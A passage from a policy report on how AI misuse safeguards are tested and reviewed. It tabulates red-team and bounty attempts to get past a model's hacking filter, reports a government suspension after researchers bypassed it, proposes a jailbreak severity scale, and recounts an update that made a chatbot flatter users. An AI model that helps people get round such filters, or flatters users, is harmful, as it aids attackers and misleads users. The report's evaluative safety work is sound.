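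The list also excludes scams that involve no malware from the hacking filter's scope. If a tester got Fable to write a convincing scam letter, that wouldn't count as a failure of the filter, though the company might well need another safeguard.

Next, the tester has to specify the attacker's skill, budget and time. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The people playing the attacker should be at least as skilled and well equipped as the attackers they stand in for. Clymer and colleagues would also pay them large sums for success and make sure they hold no shares in the developer, because otherwise they may fail to break the safeguards only because they didn't try very hard.

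Testers should attack the version that customers will get, using tasks that the model could complete without the safeguards. If the model lacks the skill for a task, its failure doesn't show that the safeguards work. Anthropic therefore chose hacking tasks that two older models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, could usually finish.

A pass or fail result is not much use, because skilled testers nearly always get through eventually. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found in December 2025 that safeguards were improving but still vulnerable. According to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*, every system the institute had tested could be bypassed, although finding a universal jailbreak no longer took just minutes. It is therefore more useful to report how many hours and attempts the bypass took, how much expertise it required, and how much of the harmful task the attacker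 completed.

Testers also need to send harmless requests, since a filter that blocked everything would pass any attack test. GovAI wants developers to publish false positive rates alongside their robustness results. It also points out that current evaluations mostly examine safeguards around the model and leave out access controls and monitoring after release.

### The attacks on Fable 5

Anthropic published the results of several attacks on Fable 5's hacking safeguards when it launched the model in June 2026.

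| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | The launch version of the safeguards | A few hours | Answers to single harmful questions |
| UK AISI, continued | The same | About two more days | Sometimes several steps of an agent's task, but no reliable way to complete a long one |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two narrow successes on simpler tasks, none universal |
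| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successes |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of short tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier attack to the launch version | One working Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | The classifiers, on a ransomware task | About 20 hours | No successes |
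| An unnamed partner | The launch version of the safeguards | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No answers to single harmful questions |

The first and last rows seem to contradict each other, probably because Fable's filter stopped people who copied known attacks but could not keep a skilled team from getting individual answers. The partner used public jailbreaks, which a developer can train a filter to stop, while UK AISI's experts developed their own. In a separate effort of about five days, Trajectory Labs also got some answers to single questions but produced no universal jailbreak.

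UK AISI also found it much harder to get long tasks past the filter than single answers. Anthropic trained the filter mainly on these long tasks, in which the model does most of the work. A single answer could still give an experienced hacker information they lack, but it leaves a novice with most of the work to do.

The bounty's 100,000 attempts were a weaker test than they sound. They averaged 36 seconds each over 1,000 hours. Participants could not automate their attacks through the API or go back a step after the filter blocked them, and real attackers can often do both. They also attacked a different model, whose safeguards included a probe trained separately from Fable's. The private bounty did use Fable, but its 2,000 failed attempts can't rule out a small success rate. Even if the attempts were independent, a success rate of about 1 in 670 would still produce 2,000 failures in a row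 about 5% of the time.

The automated attacker gives the cleanest comparison because the attacker and the tasks were the same for each model. Anthropic built it from a version of Opus 4.7 without refusal training and let it go back or start again whenever it was blocked. It completed 73% of the tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8, both with their normal safeguards, but 5% on Fable 5. Most of that drop should come from Fable 5's stronger safeguards.

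There are two reasons to be cautious about the 5%. First, Anthropic had trained the filter partly on attacks from its own automated red-teamers, so the test may have resembled the training. Second, the test used tasks that people could have done directly with Opus 4.8, as stand-ins for harder tasks that only Fable can do. The result applies to those harder tasks only if the filter recognises them equally well.

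UK AISI warned that its results were interim, that it had little time, and that it had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks. It also warned against comparing Fable with other models by the number of hours UK AISI took. The few hours in the first row therefore don't show that Fable was weaker than a model that lasted longer in an earlier test.

Anthropic had expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but it didn't say what would count as a failure. The safeguards met that standard for long tasks but not for single questions. Trajectory Labs' Firefox exploit, which took five days, was a borderline case. Anthropic called breaking the safeguards "extremely difficult", which is a fair description of complete attacks but overstates how hard it was to get individual answers.

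Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks would make such results easier to compare. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it unlocks, how easily somebody can turn it into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. The four scores combine into a level from 0 to 4. Assessors may raise the level if it seems to understate the danger, but may not lower it. The ratings would be more convincing if somebody other than the developer assigned them.

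### China's pass marks

In the American and British reviews, a developer can release a model whatever the results of the safeguard tests. China's filing system is stricter because a national standard sets pass marks for the answers and refusals of the model behind a public service. The current version, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which discusses an earlier draft, describes these requirements as the practical detail behind the 2023 Interim Measures.

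The standard lists 31 risks and suggests three main tests of what the model produces.

| Test | Minimum number of questions | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Is the content safe? | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software, drawn from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Does the model refuse what it should? | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
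| Does it answer what it should? | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |

Providers should update the question banks at least once a month. They must also repeat their own assessment after an important change to the model, warn users that repeated illegal inputs will lead to suspension, and have enough staff to monitor the service.

The third test is a good idea because a provider can't pass it by making the model refuse everything. GovAI wants to expose the same problem by publishing false positive rates. The questions that a model should answer cover subjects that a nervous provider might otherwise block completely, such as China's political system, history and culture, as well as gender and health.

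The pass marks are less demanding than they look. The standard requires at least 20 test questions for each of 14 risks, and 20 questions is 1% of the smallest permitted bank. If five risks had only 20 questions each in a bank of that size, a model could get all of those questions wrong and still be expected to score 95%, provided it got the rest right. The refusal sample is also small enough that a model that refuses only 93% of the questions it should refuse would pass a 300-question test about one time in ten.

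The 90% mark also applies to the model's raw output, before the rest of the product processes it, so it tests the model's training more than the filters around it. For attacks on the model's inputs, the suggested assessment mostly checks that the provider has monitoring, attack detection, and logs. It doesn't require anyone to spend days trying to break in, so a service could pass easily and still be vulnerable to a skilled attacker.

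Most of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination, business conduct and the rights of other people. None is specifically about help with biological weapons or hacking, although a general item on illegal content might cover some of it. The standard includes no test of what the model could do without safeguards. Because it covers services, it doesn't apply to a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro downloaded abroad. Georgetown University's CSET, which translated the standard, thinks it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter parts in such a competitive market.

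A question bank like this suits harms that are common and individually limited, such as discriminatory answers, where a 90% success rate is informative. It is a poor guide to the risk of harms that are serious even if they happen only once.

### From test results to a safety case

For a rare catastrophe, the reviewer needs an argument that connects the hours of red-teaming to the chance of disaster. This argument is a safety case, like those UN rules require from makers of driverless cars. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for AI misuse.

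The simpler kind is an inability case, which argues that the model isn't capable enough to do the harm. UK AISI has published a template for hacking that divides the risk into combinations of an attacker, a method and a target, so that capability tests can address each combination. After the June tests, nobody could argue that Mythos 5 was incapable of hacking small, badly protected networks. Releasing the same model to everyone as Fable 5 therefore depended on the other kind of case, which accepts that the model is dangerous and argues that the safeguards will prevent misuse.

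Clymer and colleagues work through an example of the second kind. Experts write a set of requests that covers the steps to a particular harm. Each red-teamer then tries to get useful answers to them, and the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means the answer is as helpful as one from the model without safeguards.

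Account bans would constantly interrupt this test, so Clymer and colleagues measure bans separately. The red-teamers keep their accounts, but each time the product would have banned them, the developer adds the time it would take to get a new one. A second team works out how long that is.

The next step is to estimate how many attackers the extra work would stop. If *a* people try each year, each success does damage *D*, and somebody who spends time *t* has a chance *p(t)* of succeeding, then

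*yearly risk = a × D × average of p(t) over all attackers*

Safeguards move the curve *p(t)* to the right, because attackers have to spend time on evasion as well as on the task itself:

*p with safeguards (task time + evasion time) = p without safeguards (task time)*

Suppose ten novices try every year. Six give up after a month, three after three months and one after six months. Suppose also that the safeguards make one month's progress take three months, and three months' progress take six.

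| Time before giving up | People | Chance of success with no AI | With an unprotected model | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6 | 0% | 1% | About 0% |
| 3 months | 3 | 0.5% | 5% | 1% |
| 6 months | 1 | 2% | 10% | 5% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.035 | 0.31 | 0.08 |

The unprotected model adds 0.275 successes a year, or one about every three and a half years. Safeguards reduce this to 0.045, or one about every 22 years, which removes more than four fifths of the added risk. Whether that is enough depends on *D*. Once every 22 years might be tolerable for an extra break-in at a small company, but not for an extra epidemic. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* argues that linking tests to risk lets developers set thresholds beforehand, so that a release decision follows transparently from the results.

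The case also has to hold after release. In the example, the red team keeps working, and the developer has a month to correct any rise in risk before it crosses the limit. Clymer and colleagues ran a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated every safeguard. The risk took three months to pass the limit because novices need a long time to finish a project of this kind. A one-month response was therefore fast enough.

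That reasoning works much less well for hacking, because somebody with a working jailbreak might break into a company the same afternoon. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast-moving threats as an open problem. Their method therefore fits biological weapons best, but most of the June evidence about Fable concerns hacking.

They also acknowledge that this is a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Experts have to guess how many people will try and how long they will persist, and changing those guesses can change the result a lot. The method is still useful because people have to write their guesses down. An official who thinks 50 people a year would try, rather than 10, can see that the estimated risk is five times higher.

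A safety case also shows which evidence is weak. Clymer and colleagues require the tested safeguards to be no stronger than the real ones, but Anthropic could say only that the safeguards in the bounty were similar. Clymer and colleagues also let a developer use the red team's attacks for routine patching but not for other training, because the filter could otherwise become good at stopping only those attacks. The automated attacker may not meet that condition. UK AISI's team easily meets the requirement that testers be more skilled than the novices they represent.

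AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* looked at what four companies had published about biological misuse, and judged that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had given decent evidence of robustness but not a full safety case. The June hacking results also fall short of a full safety case, because they show how much effort it takes to beat the filter but not how many attackers that effort would deter.

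GovAI recommends judging safeguards separately for each way customers can reach a model. For example, a safety case for Anthropic's own app might rely on banning people who repeatedly trigger the filter. But in the hospital's help-desk tool, the software firm's single account may carry requests from dozens of hospitals, so Anthropic would either cut them all off or never ban the account.

### Adding up the two layers

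Multiplying the failure rates of government review and a filter can be a misleading way to estimate how well they work together. Suppose there are 1,000 dangers, each a specific way a model could help someone do serious harm. Review misses 20% of them, and the filter misses 5% of the dangers its designers knew to target.

| Arrangement | Stopped by review | Stopped by the filter | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|
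| Review can block a release, and the filter fails independently | 800 | 190 | 10 (1%) |
| Review can block a release, but the filter misses half of what review missed | 800 | 100 | 100 (10%) |
| Review only informs the filter, which misses half of what review missed | 0 | 860 | 140 (14%) |

The first row comes from multiplying, since 5% of 20% is 1%. But a company often builds its filter from what the tests found. If no tester discovered that the model could help make a certain poison, that poison won't be in the filter's policy or training examples. The filter will then stop requests about it only if they resemble something the filter was built to catch. If the filter misses half of the dangers that testing missed, 10% get through instead of 1%.

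In the last row, the reviewers can't stop anything themselves. The filter misses 40 of the 800 dangers they found (5%) and 100 of the 200 they missed (50%).

The general formula is

*share getting through = m × b + (1 − m) × (1 − k) × a*

where *m* is the share of dangers that review misses, *k* is the share of the dangers it finds for which it stops the release, and *a* and *b* are the filter's miss rates on the dangers that review found and missed. The last two rows of the table have the same *m*, *a* and *b*. Only *k* differs, rising from 0 to 1 when reviewers can block, and that cuts the total from 14% to 10%.

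Reducing *b* would achieve more. If somebody else searched the places the reviewers had neglected, and *b* fell from 50% to 5%, only 5% of dangers would get through, even if the reviewers could not block anything. Blocking is also mostly redundant in this example, because the filter would have handled 760 of the 800 dangers the reviewers would hold back. That is a good reason to save blocking for harms so severe that a 5% miss rate is unacceptable.

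Open-weight models reverse this conclusion. A malicious user can remove the filter, so *a* and *b* are both 100%. The share of dangers that get through is then 20% if review can block the release and 100% if it can't.

The third row is closest to current American practice, since Executive Order 14409 gives reviewers no power over a release. It also resembles the Fable 5 case, where testing found a dangerous skill and the company released the model with a filter targeting that skill.

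The percentages are invented, but the same mistake is easy to make with real ones. If the company tests its filter only on dangers that the reviewers found, it will report a miss rate of 5%, while the true rate across all 1,000 dangers is 14%. Multiplying that true rate by the reviewers' 20% miss rate is also wrong, because it gives 2.8% when the right answer with a blocking review is 10%. The correct calculation uses the filter's miss rate on the dangers that the reviewers missed.

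Nobody can directly measure *b*, the filter's miss rate on dangerous tasks that reviewers failed to find, because those tasks are unknown. But reviewers could estimate it roughly by withholding some of their findings from the developer. Suppose they find 40 dangerous tasks, tell the developer about 30 and withhold ten. If the finished filter misses one of the 30 but four of the ten, it works much better on the tasks the developer knew about. The real value of *b* is probably higher than four in ten, since the reviewers were able to find the ten withheld tasks. They should give those tasks to the developer as soon as the test is finished.

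### When both layers fail together

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this kind of overlap can matter. If ten safety measures each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, the combined failure rate would still be 10%.

Dung and Mai checked seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended against seven general conditions in which such techniques might fail. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many weaknesses, though they also found considerable variation. Their theoretical analysis covered methods of training and designing models but not safety evaluations, so it doesn't show how much the weaknesses of a government review and an output filter overlap. They thought the measures they left out were promising,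 partly because those measures work so differently.

Still, at least one of their conditions would plausibly affect both layers. If a new model is suddenly far more capable than the last one, the reviewers' tests may be too easy to measure its abilities, and the filter's training examples may describe outdated attacks. Both layers may also rely on the same few experts to list the threats worth checking.

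Dung and Mai conclude that a measure that fails in different cases from the others can be worth more than a more reliable one that fails in the same cases. In the earlier example, suppose a company has reviewers who can block a release, and must choose between the filter and a team that investigates customer complaints and unusual account activity. The team misses 30% of dangers, whether or not the reviewers found them, which is about twice the filter's overall miss rate of 14%. But of the 200 dangers that review missed, the team would let through 60 and the filter 100.

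Governments still have good reason to share their findings with developers. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the institute's results inform its day-to-day work with AI companies and strengthen the safeguards in real systems. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers found weaknesses in early versions of the company's classifiers, including a universal jailbreak. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses and made deeper changes in response to the universal jailbreak.

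In the example, a filter designed without the reviewers' findings might miss 500 of the 1,000 dangers. With the findings, it misses 140. Sharing the findings improves the filter except against dangers the reviewers missed, so treating it as an independent second check is a mistake.

Sharing does harm if it replaces the developer's own search, and both sides have reasons to let that happen. Reviewers with 30 days may skip a slow test because the product will have a filter. The company may loosen the filter because the government has examined the model. Suppose the reviewers become less careful and miss 40% of dangers instead of 20%, and the filter stops half of those. Then 20% get through, as many as careful reviewers would have let through with no filter. The first condition on Dung and Mai's list, an unwillingness to make the sacrifices safety requires, matters here because an approaching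 launch date can shorten both the review and the work on the filter.

Relying on the other layer can be a sound decision if somebody makes it openly, as when Anthropic released Fable to the general public. But such a decision depends on how strong the filter is, and the filter keeps changing. Reviewers should therefore record which of their conclusions depend on the filter and how much effort they needed to get past it. A company that later wants its filter to block fewer requests, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.2, could then repeat the reviewers' attacks on the new version before releasing it.

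## After release: safeguard failures, model updates and repeat review

A reviewer's conclusions can go out of date after release if somebody finds a way past a safeguard or the company changes the product. In June 2026, the US government faced a reported bypass and had no agreed way to judge how serious it was. It responded by forcing a frontier model off the market, which it had never done before.

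### Three days on sale

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. The company had told the government the date several times and nobody had objected, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

That week, researchers at Amazon tested Fable's safeguards and got past some of them. Fable identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, promptly told the company. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised the finding on Thursday 11 June, during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day and added that the hacking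 abilities of every company's frontier models were a worry. By Friday morning, at least five more companies had called senior officials, according to Axios.

Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a "national security threat", with no further details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get government approval before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including its own employees. US export rules count giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it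 had cut off everyone's access to both models, while its other models stayed online.

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The version with fewer safeguards therefore returned first, to users the government had approved. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July.

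### Was the response proportionate?

Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Officials told reporters they feared that hostile users could jailbreak the models, and that they thought Mythos had hacking skills no other model on the market matched. One official told Axios that any model at that level would have to go through the administration until the government had strengthened its own defences. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic, and said the controls would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Tom's Hardware reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, said Anthropic had refused to fix the bypass. Sacks denied any link to the government's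 earlier quarrels with the company.

The bypass may not have been the only reason. Herrera and Nolan cite Washington Post reporting that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China.

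Anthropic argued mainly that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws in Amazon's report. Every model it tried, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one demonstration of an exploit. These tests are good evidence that Amazon's results were harmless in themselves, but weaker evidence about what else the same method might have unlocked. Anthropic also reported only that the other models "could" find the flaws, not how often they did. The frequency matters because a model that finds a flaw in every attempt is more useful to an attacker than one that finds it once in 50 attempts.

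Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and called the government's response wildly disproportionate, according to The Decoder. She thought the model had done exactly what defenders need. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) describes an open letter in which about 100 security professionals asked the government to lift the controls. They accepted that Mythos-class models are very good at finding and exploiting flaws, but said they were not uniquely so. Many signatories probably wanted the tool back, but their claim about other models matches Anthropic's tests.

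Other critics objected more to the process than to the decision. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that government may need to block truly dangerous models, but calls this use of the power arbitrary because it came after release, without formal testing or an agreed threshold. Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that officials acted before the testing process in Executive Order 14409 could have started. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress didn't write the export laws for software that people use over the internet without receiving a copy.

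Speed is the easiest part of the government's response to defend. On the Thursday evening, nobody could be sure whether Amazon had found a narrow bypass or the first sign of a broad one. A pause of a few days would have let government testers settle that question by trying the method on harder tasks. Keeping the model from every customer for 18 days is much harder to justify. Anthropic had said on the first evening that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and government testers could have checked that claim.

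The way the dispute ended also supports Anthropic's account. The repaired product sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which can find the same flaws. Officials who thought finding those flaws was too dangerous to allow would have had no reason to accept this repair. They may have valued Anthropic's promises of closer cooperation more than the repair itself.

### A filter for one technique

Anthropic trained the new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in routine coding. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. It published no figure for the false alarms, so outsiders can't weigh them against the 99%.

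Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* objects that the filter leaves the model's abilities unchanged and does nothing about undiscovered techniques. The first point is true of every output filter. The second is a little too strong, since a classifier often catches close variants of the attacks it was trained on, but Anthropic's 99% figure covers only the attack that Amazon reported. A tester judging a repair would also want results on variants the developer hasn't seen, on attacks that earlier filters stopped, and on harmless traffic.

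CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, but the only public source for its verdict that they were "extraordinarily strong" is Anthropic, the company it was assessing. If Anthropic reported the verdict accurately, it counts against the government's decision as much as it supports the repair, because it covers the safeguards running on 12 June. The government's own testers could apparently have told officials this before the letter went out.

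Four weeks after Fable's return, the research group FAR.AI published independent test results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It measured how much it would cost an attacker to reliably get four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be made to help for under $300. FAR.AI tested Fable only after the repair, so the result can't show how much the new classifier contributed.

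Users' impressions are a poor guide to the effects of a safeguard change. A columnist for the law firm Steptoe found Fable "even touchier" after its return, having earlier seen it refuse patent questions because the patents covered medicines. Those refusals seem to have come from the biology filter, but Anthropic had just changed the hacking filter.

### Demanding that no bypass exist

During the talks, officials reportedly insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, a demand no developer could have met. UK AISI had bypassed the safeguards of every system it had tested by December 2025, so applying the rule to every developer would have left no models on the market, including those whose safeguards could be bypassed for $300. In its statement, Anthropic made a similar point about the rule's effect on new releases.

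Nobody could have verified compliance either, since no number of failed attacks proves that the next one will fail. A developer could only get closer by blocking everything that resembles an attack, which in hacking includes most of what defenders do. Moussouris had predicted that the bypass "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would weaken the model for defenders. The prediction was half right, because Anthropic did block the technique, but the fix interrupted ordinary programmers more often.

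A rule like this also discourages people from looking for problems. If one narrow finding can take a product away from hundreds of millions of users, a company's own testers and investors have a reason to keep quiet about what they find, and its rivals have a reason to report trivial findings as emergencies. Some Amazon employees were already joking that their company had "snitched".

The government didn't hold to the demand, and lifted the controls even though Anthropic still said complete protection was probably impossible. A more useful requirement would state how much effort a bypass must take and how much harm it may allow. Both sides would then need a common way to measure the effort and harm of a particular bypass.

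### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, could serve as that measure. It rates jailbreaks from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors add up four scores, but if the first, capability gain, is zero, they stop and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.

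The table applies the draft to Amazon's finding and to an invented case. In the invented case, a jailbreak posted on a public forum lets people with little skill use Fable to carry out complete attacks on water companies' control systems.

| What assessors score | Amazon's finding | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability gain:** how far beyond existing tools does it take the attacker? | None, on Anthropic's evidence | Very high: experts would struggle to do this with other tools |
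| **Breadth:** how many kinds of target or task does it work on? | Fairly low: several flaws, but one kind of work | High: every stage of an attack, at many companies |
| **Ease of use:** how much skill and effort turns it into an attack? | Mixed: an easy method, but the researchers did part of the work by hand | High: it works on the first try |
| **Discoverability:** how easily can an attacker get hold of it? | High, once the press had described it | Full marks: it is already public |
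| **Result** | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that Anthropic's example of a CJS-4 jailbreak is a publicly shared prompt that works on many offensive tasks.

Amazon's finding was easy to use and widely known, but it gets the lowest rating only because it scored zero for capability gain. An official who believed that Fable found flaws more reliably than other models might raise that score to one. The other three scores would then count, and the rating could rise well above zero, so the people who set the capability gain score largely decide the result. For a finding that might lead to a suspension, CAISI could run the weaker models itself and publish how often each one succeeded.

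A technique that a trusted researcher keeps confidential scores zero on discoverability, but it could leak suddenly. Assessors should therefore score a confidential finding a second time as if it were public, so that everyone knows beforehand how serious a leak would be. They may also raise a rating, for instance if no repair is likely soon or if two findings are worse in combination.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that Anthropic modelled its draft jailbreak scoring system on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used for about two decades to rate the severity of software flaws. People often mistake CVSS severity for risk. A flaw with a very high score may be less urgent than a moderate one that criminals are already using. A jailbreak score has the same limit, so a company also needs to search its logs for people using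 the technique.

The idea has since spread beyond Anthropic and its partners. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, proposed its own system in November for rating jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. A shared scale would have helped in June, when Anthropic called the finding minor and officials called it dangerous without a common definition of either word. But scores have no legal effect, so the government could still act on a jailbreak rated CJS-0.

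### What Anthropic promised

When the controls ended, Anthropic made four commitments. Steptoe's columnist describes its promises as conditions of Fable's return, whereas Anthropic presents them as voluntary.

| Commitment | Main details | What has followed in public |
|---|---|---|
| Access before release | For models that advance national security capabilities, government partners get earlier access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them test both | Very little that outsiders can check |
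| Fast information sharing | Anthropic tells the government about significant jailbreaks and misuse, and lets it test the repairs | A public channel for reporting hacking jailbreaks |
| Joint research | Dedicated teams, and a "significant" share of computing power for government testing | Anthropic named no amount or date |
| A common industry standard | Shared, voluntary rules for security and evaluation | Several proposals, none binding |

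The first commitment matters most for combining the two layers, because it covers the safeguards as well as the model. A government that tests only the model's capabilities learns what the filter has to stop, but not whether the filter stops it. CAISI has published little since June and the White House's framework is still secret, so outsiders can't tell how far Anthropic has kept this promise. The commitment also applies only to American partners, and by September there had been two occasions within a month when Anthropic did not give UK AISI a model to test.

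The reporting channel is the clearest result. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises its openness. Anybody can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other developers. But Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports and accepts only hacking jailbreaks, so a researcher who gets past the biology filter needs another way to report it. Most other developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

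*Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards* (Revell, 2026) reports that Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's frontier red team, publicly called for industry-wide rules in July. FAR.AI published a minimum standard the same month. It is built from defences that developers already use, so they could adopt it quickly, though the two developers whose models' safeguards were broken for under $300 would have the most work to do.

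In a June statement, Anthropic defended storing customers' data for 30 days as a way to investigate and limit jailbreaks, but in September it relaxed that rule for some business customers.

### An update that passed its tests

A product can also get worse when nobody attacks it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it flattered them. It praised bad ideas, and OpenAI later acknowledged that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. On 27 April, the company changed the system prompt to reduce this behaviour, and the next day it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about a day.

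OpenAI explained in detail on 2 May that it had combined several changes that each looked helpful on its own. One was an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes rate an answer highly because it agrees with them, so this signal weakened the one that had been limiting flattery.

The update passed OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before launch and relied on the test and trial results. The trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people tend to like flattery.

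A national security review would almost certainly have passed the update too, because the model had become no better at hacking or biology. The update changed how the model treated people who were angry or unwell, and the resulting harm shows up in the finished product over many conversations. A lack of new capabilities is therefore a poor reason to skip testing an update.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the usage figures looked good. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions, invite some users to try updates early, and announce even subtle changes. It added tests for flattery. When it launched GPT-5 that August, it reported that flattery in early live traffic was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. These are the company's own measurements,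 but they suggest that it had started to track the problem it had missed in April.

OpenAI's more recent controls begin earlier in a model's life. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes safeguards that the company published on 18 November for three stages: research, internal use and external release. Training takes place without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. During research, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. This is much faster than the day it took to restore GPT-4o, but it addresses a different danger. Replacing a public model can break products that other companies have built on it, a wider disruption than the inconvenience to a few engineers when a research run stops.

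### Agreeing on changes beforehand

Developers update their AI products too often to repeat a full review each time, but if no updates were reviewed, the original review would be out of date within months. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had the same difficulty with AI medical devices, because makers want to retrain them on new data but normally need new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

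The FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. The maker submits the plan with the device, and the FDA reviews both together. If the maker later makes a change that the plan covers, in the way the plan describes, it doesn't need to apply again. The agency's guidance of December 2024 asks for three parts:

1. A description of the specific changes the maker intends to make.
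2. A protocol for each change, covering the data, the retraining, the tests and pass marks, and how users will get the update and learn about it.
3. An assessment of each change's benefits and risks, including how several changes might interact.

Suppose the maker of a tool that reads chest scans plans to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan might require the new version to find at least 92% of tumours and wrongly flag no more than 8% of healthy scans, on a test set that the developers never train on, with separate results for each type of scanner. The maker can't release a version under the plan if it finds 94% of tumours but wrongly flags 11% of healthy scans. The plan also doesn't cover reading children's scans, so the maker would need to submit a new application to add that use.

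The third part of the plan would have suited GPT-4o, whose changes were harmful in combination. The method should also suit output filters. Anthropic retrained Fable's biology classifier in August so it would block fewer harmless questions, and the company could have agreed the terms of that update with reviewers in June. The reviewers might have let the company narrow the filter if the new version still stopped, say, 98 of 100 attacks they had stored, including some the company had never seen.

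Small losses in protection can accumulate under such a plan. If the rule allows each update to let through half a percentage point more attacks than the last, ten updates could add five points without breaking it. The rule should therefore compare every version with the one the government reviewed and limit the difference.

The method works less well for the model itself, because nobody can list everything a new general-purpose model might be able to do. The FDA can set a pass mark for detecting tumours because a scan either contains one or doesn't. It can also take a maker to court for ignoring its change plan. The American and British reviews are voluntary, so a change plan for a frontier model would be only a promise, though customers could write it into their contracts.

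### When to review again

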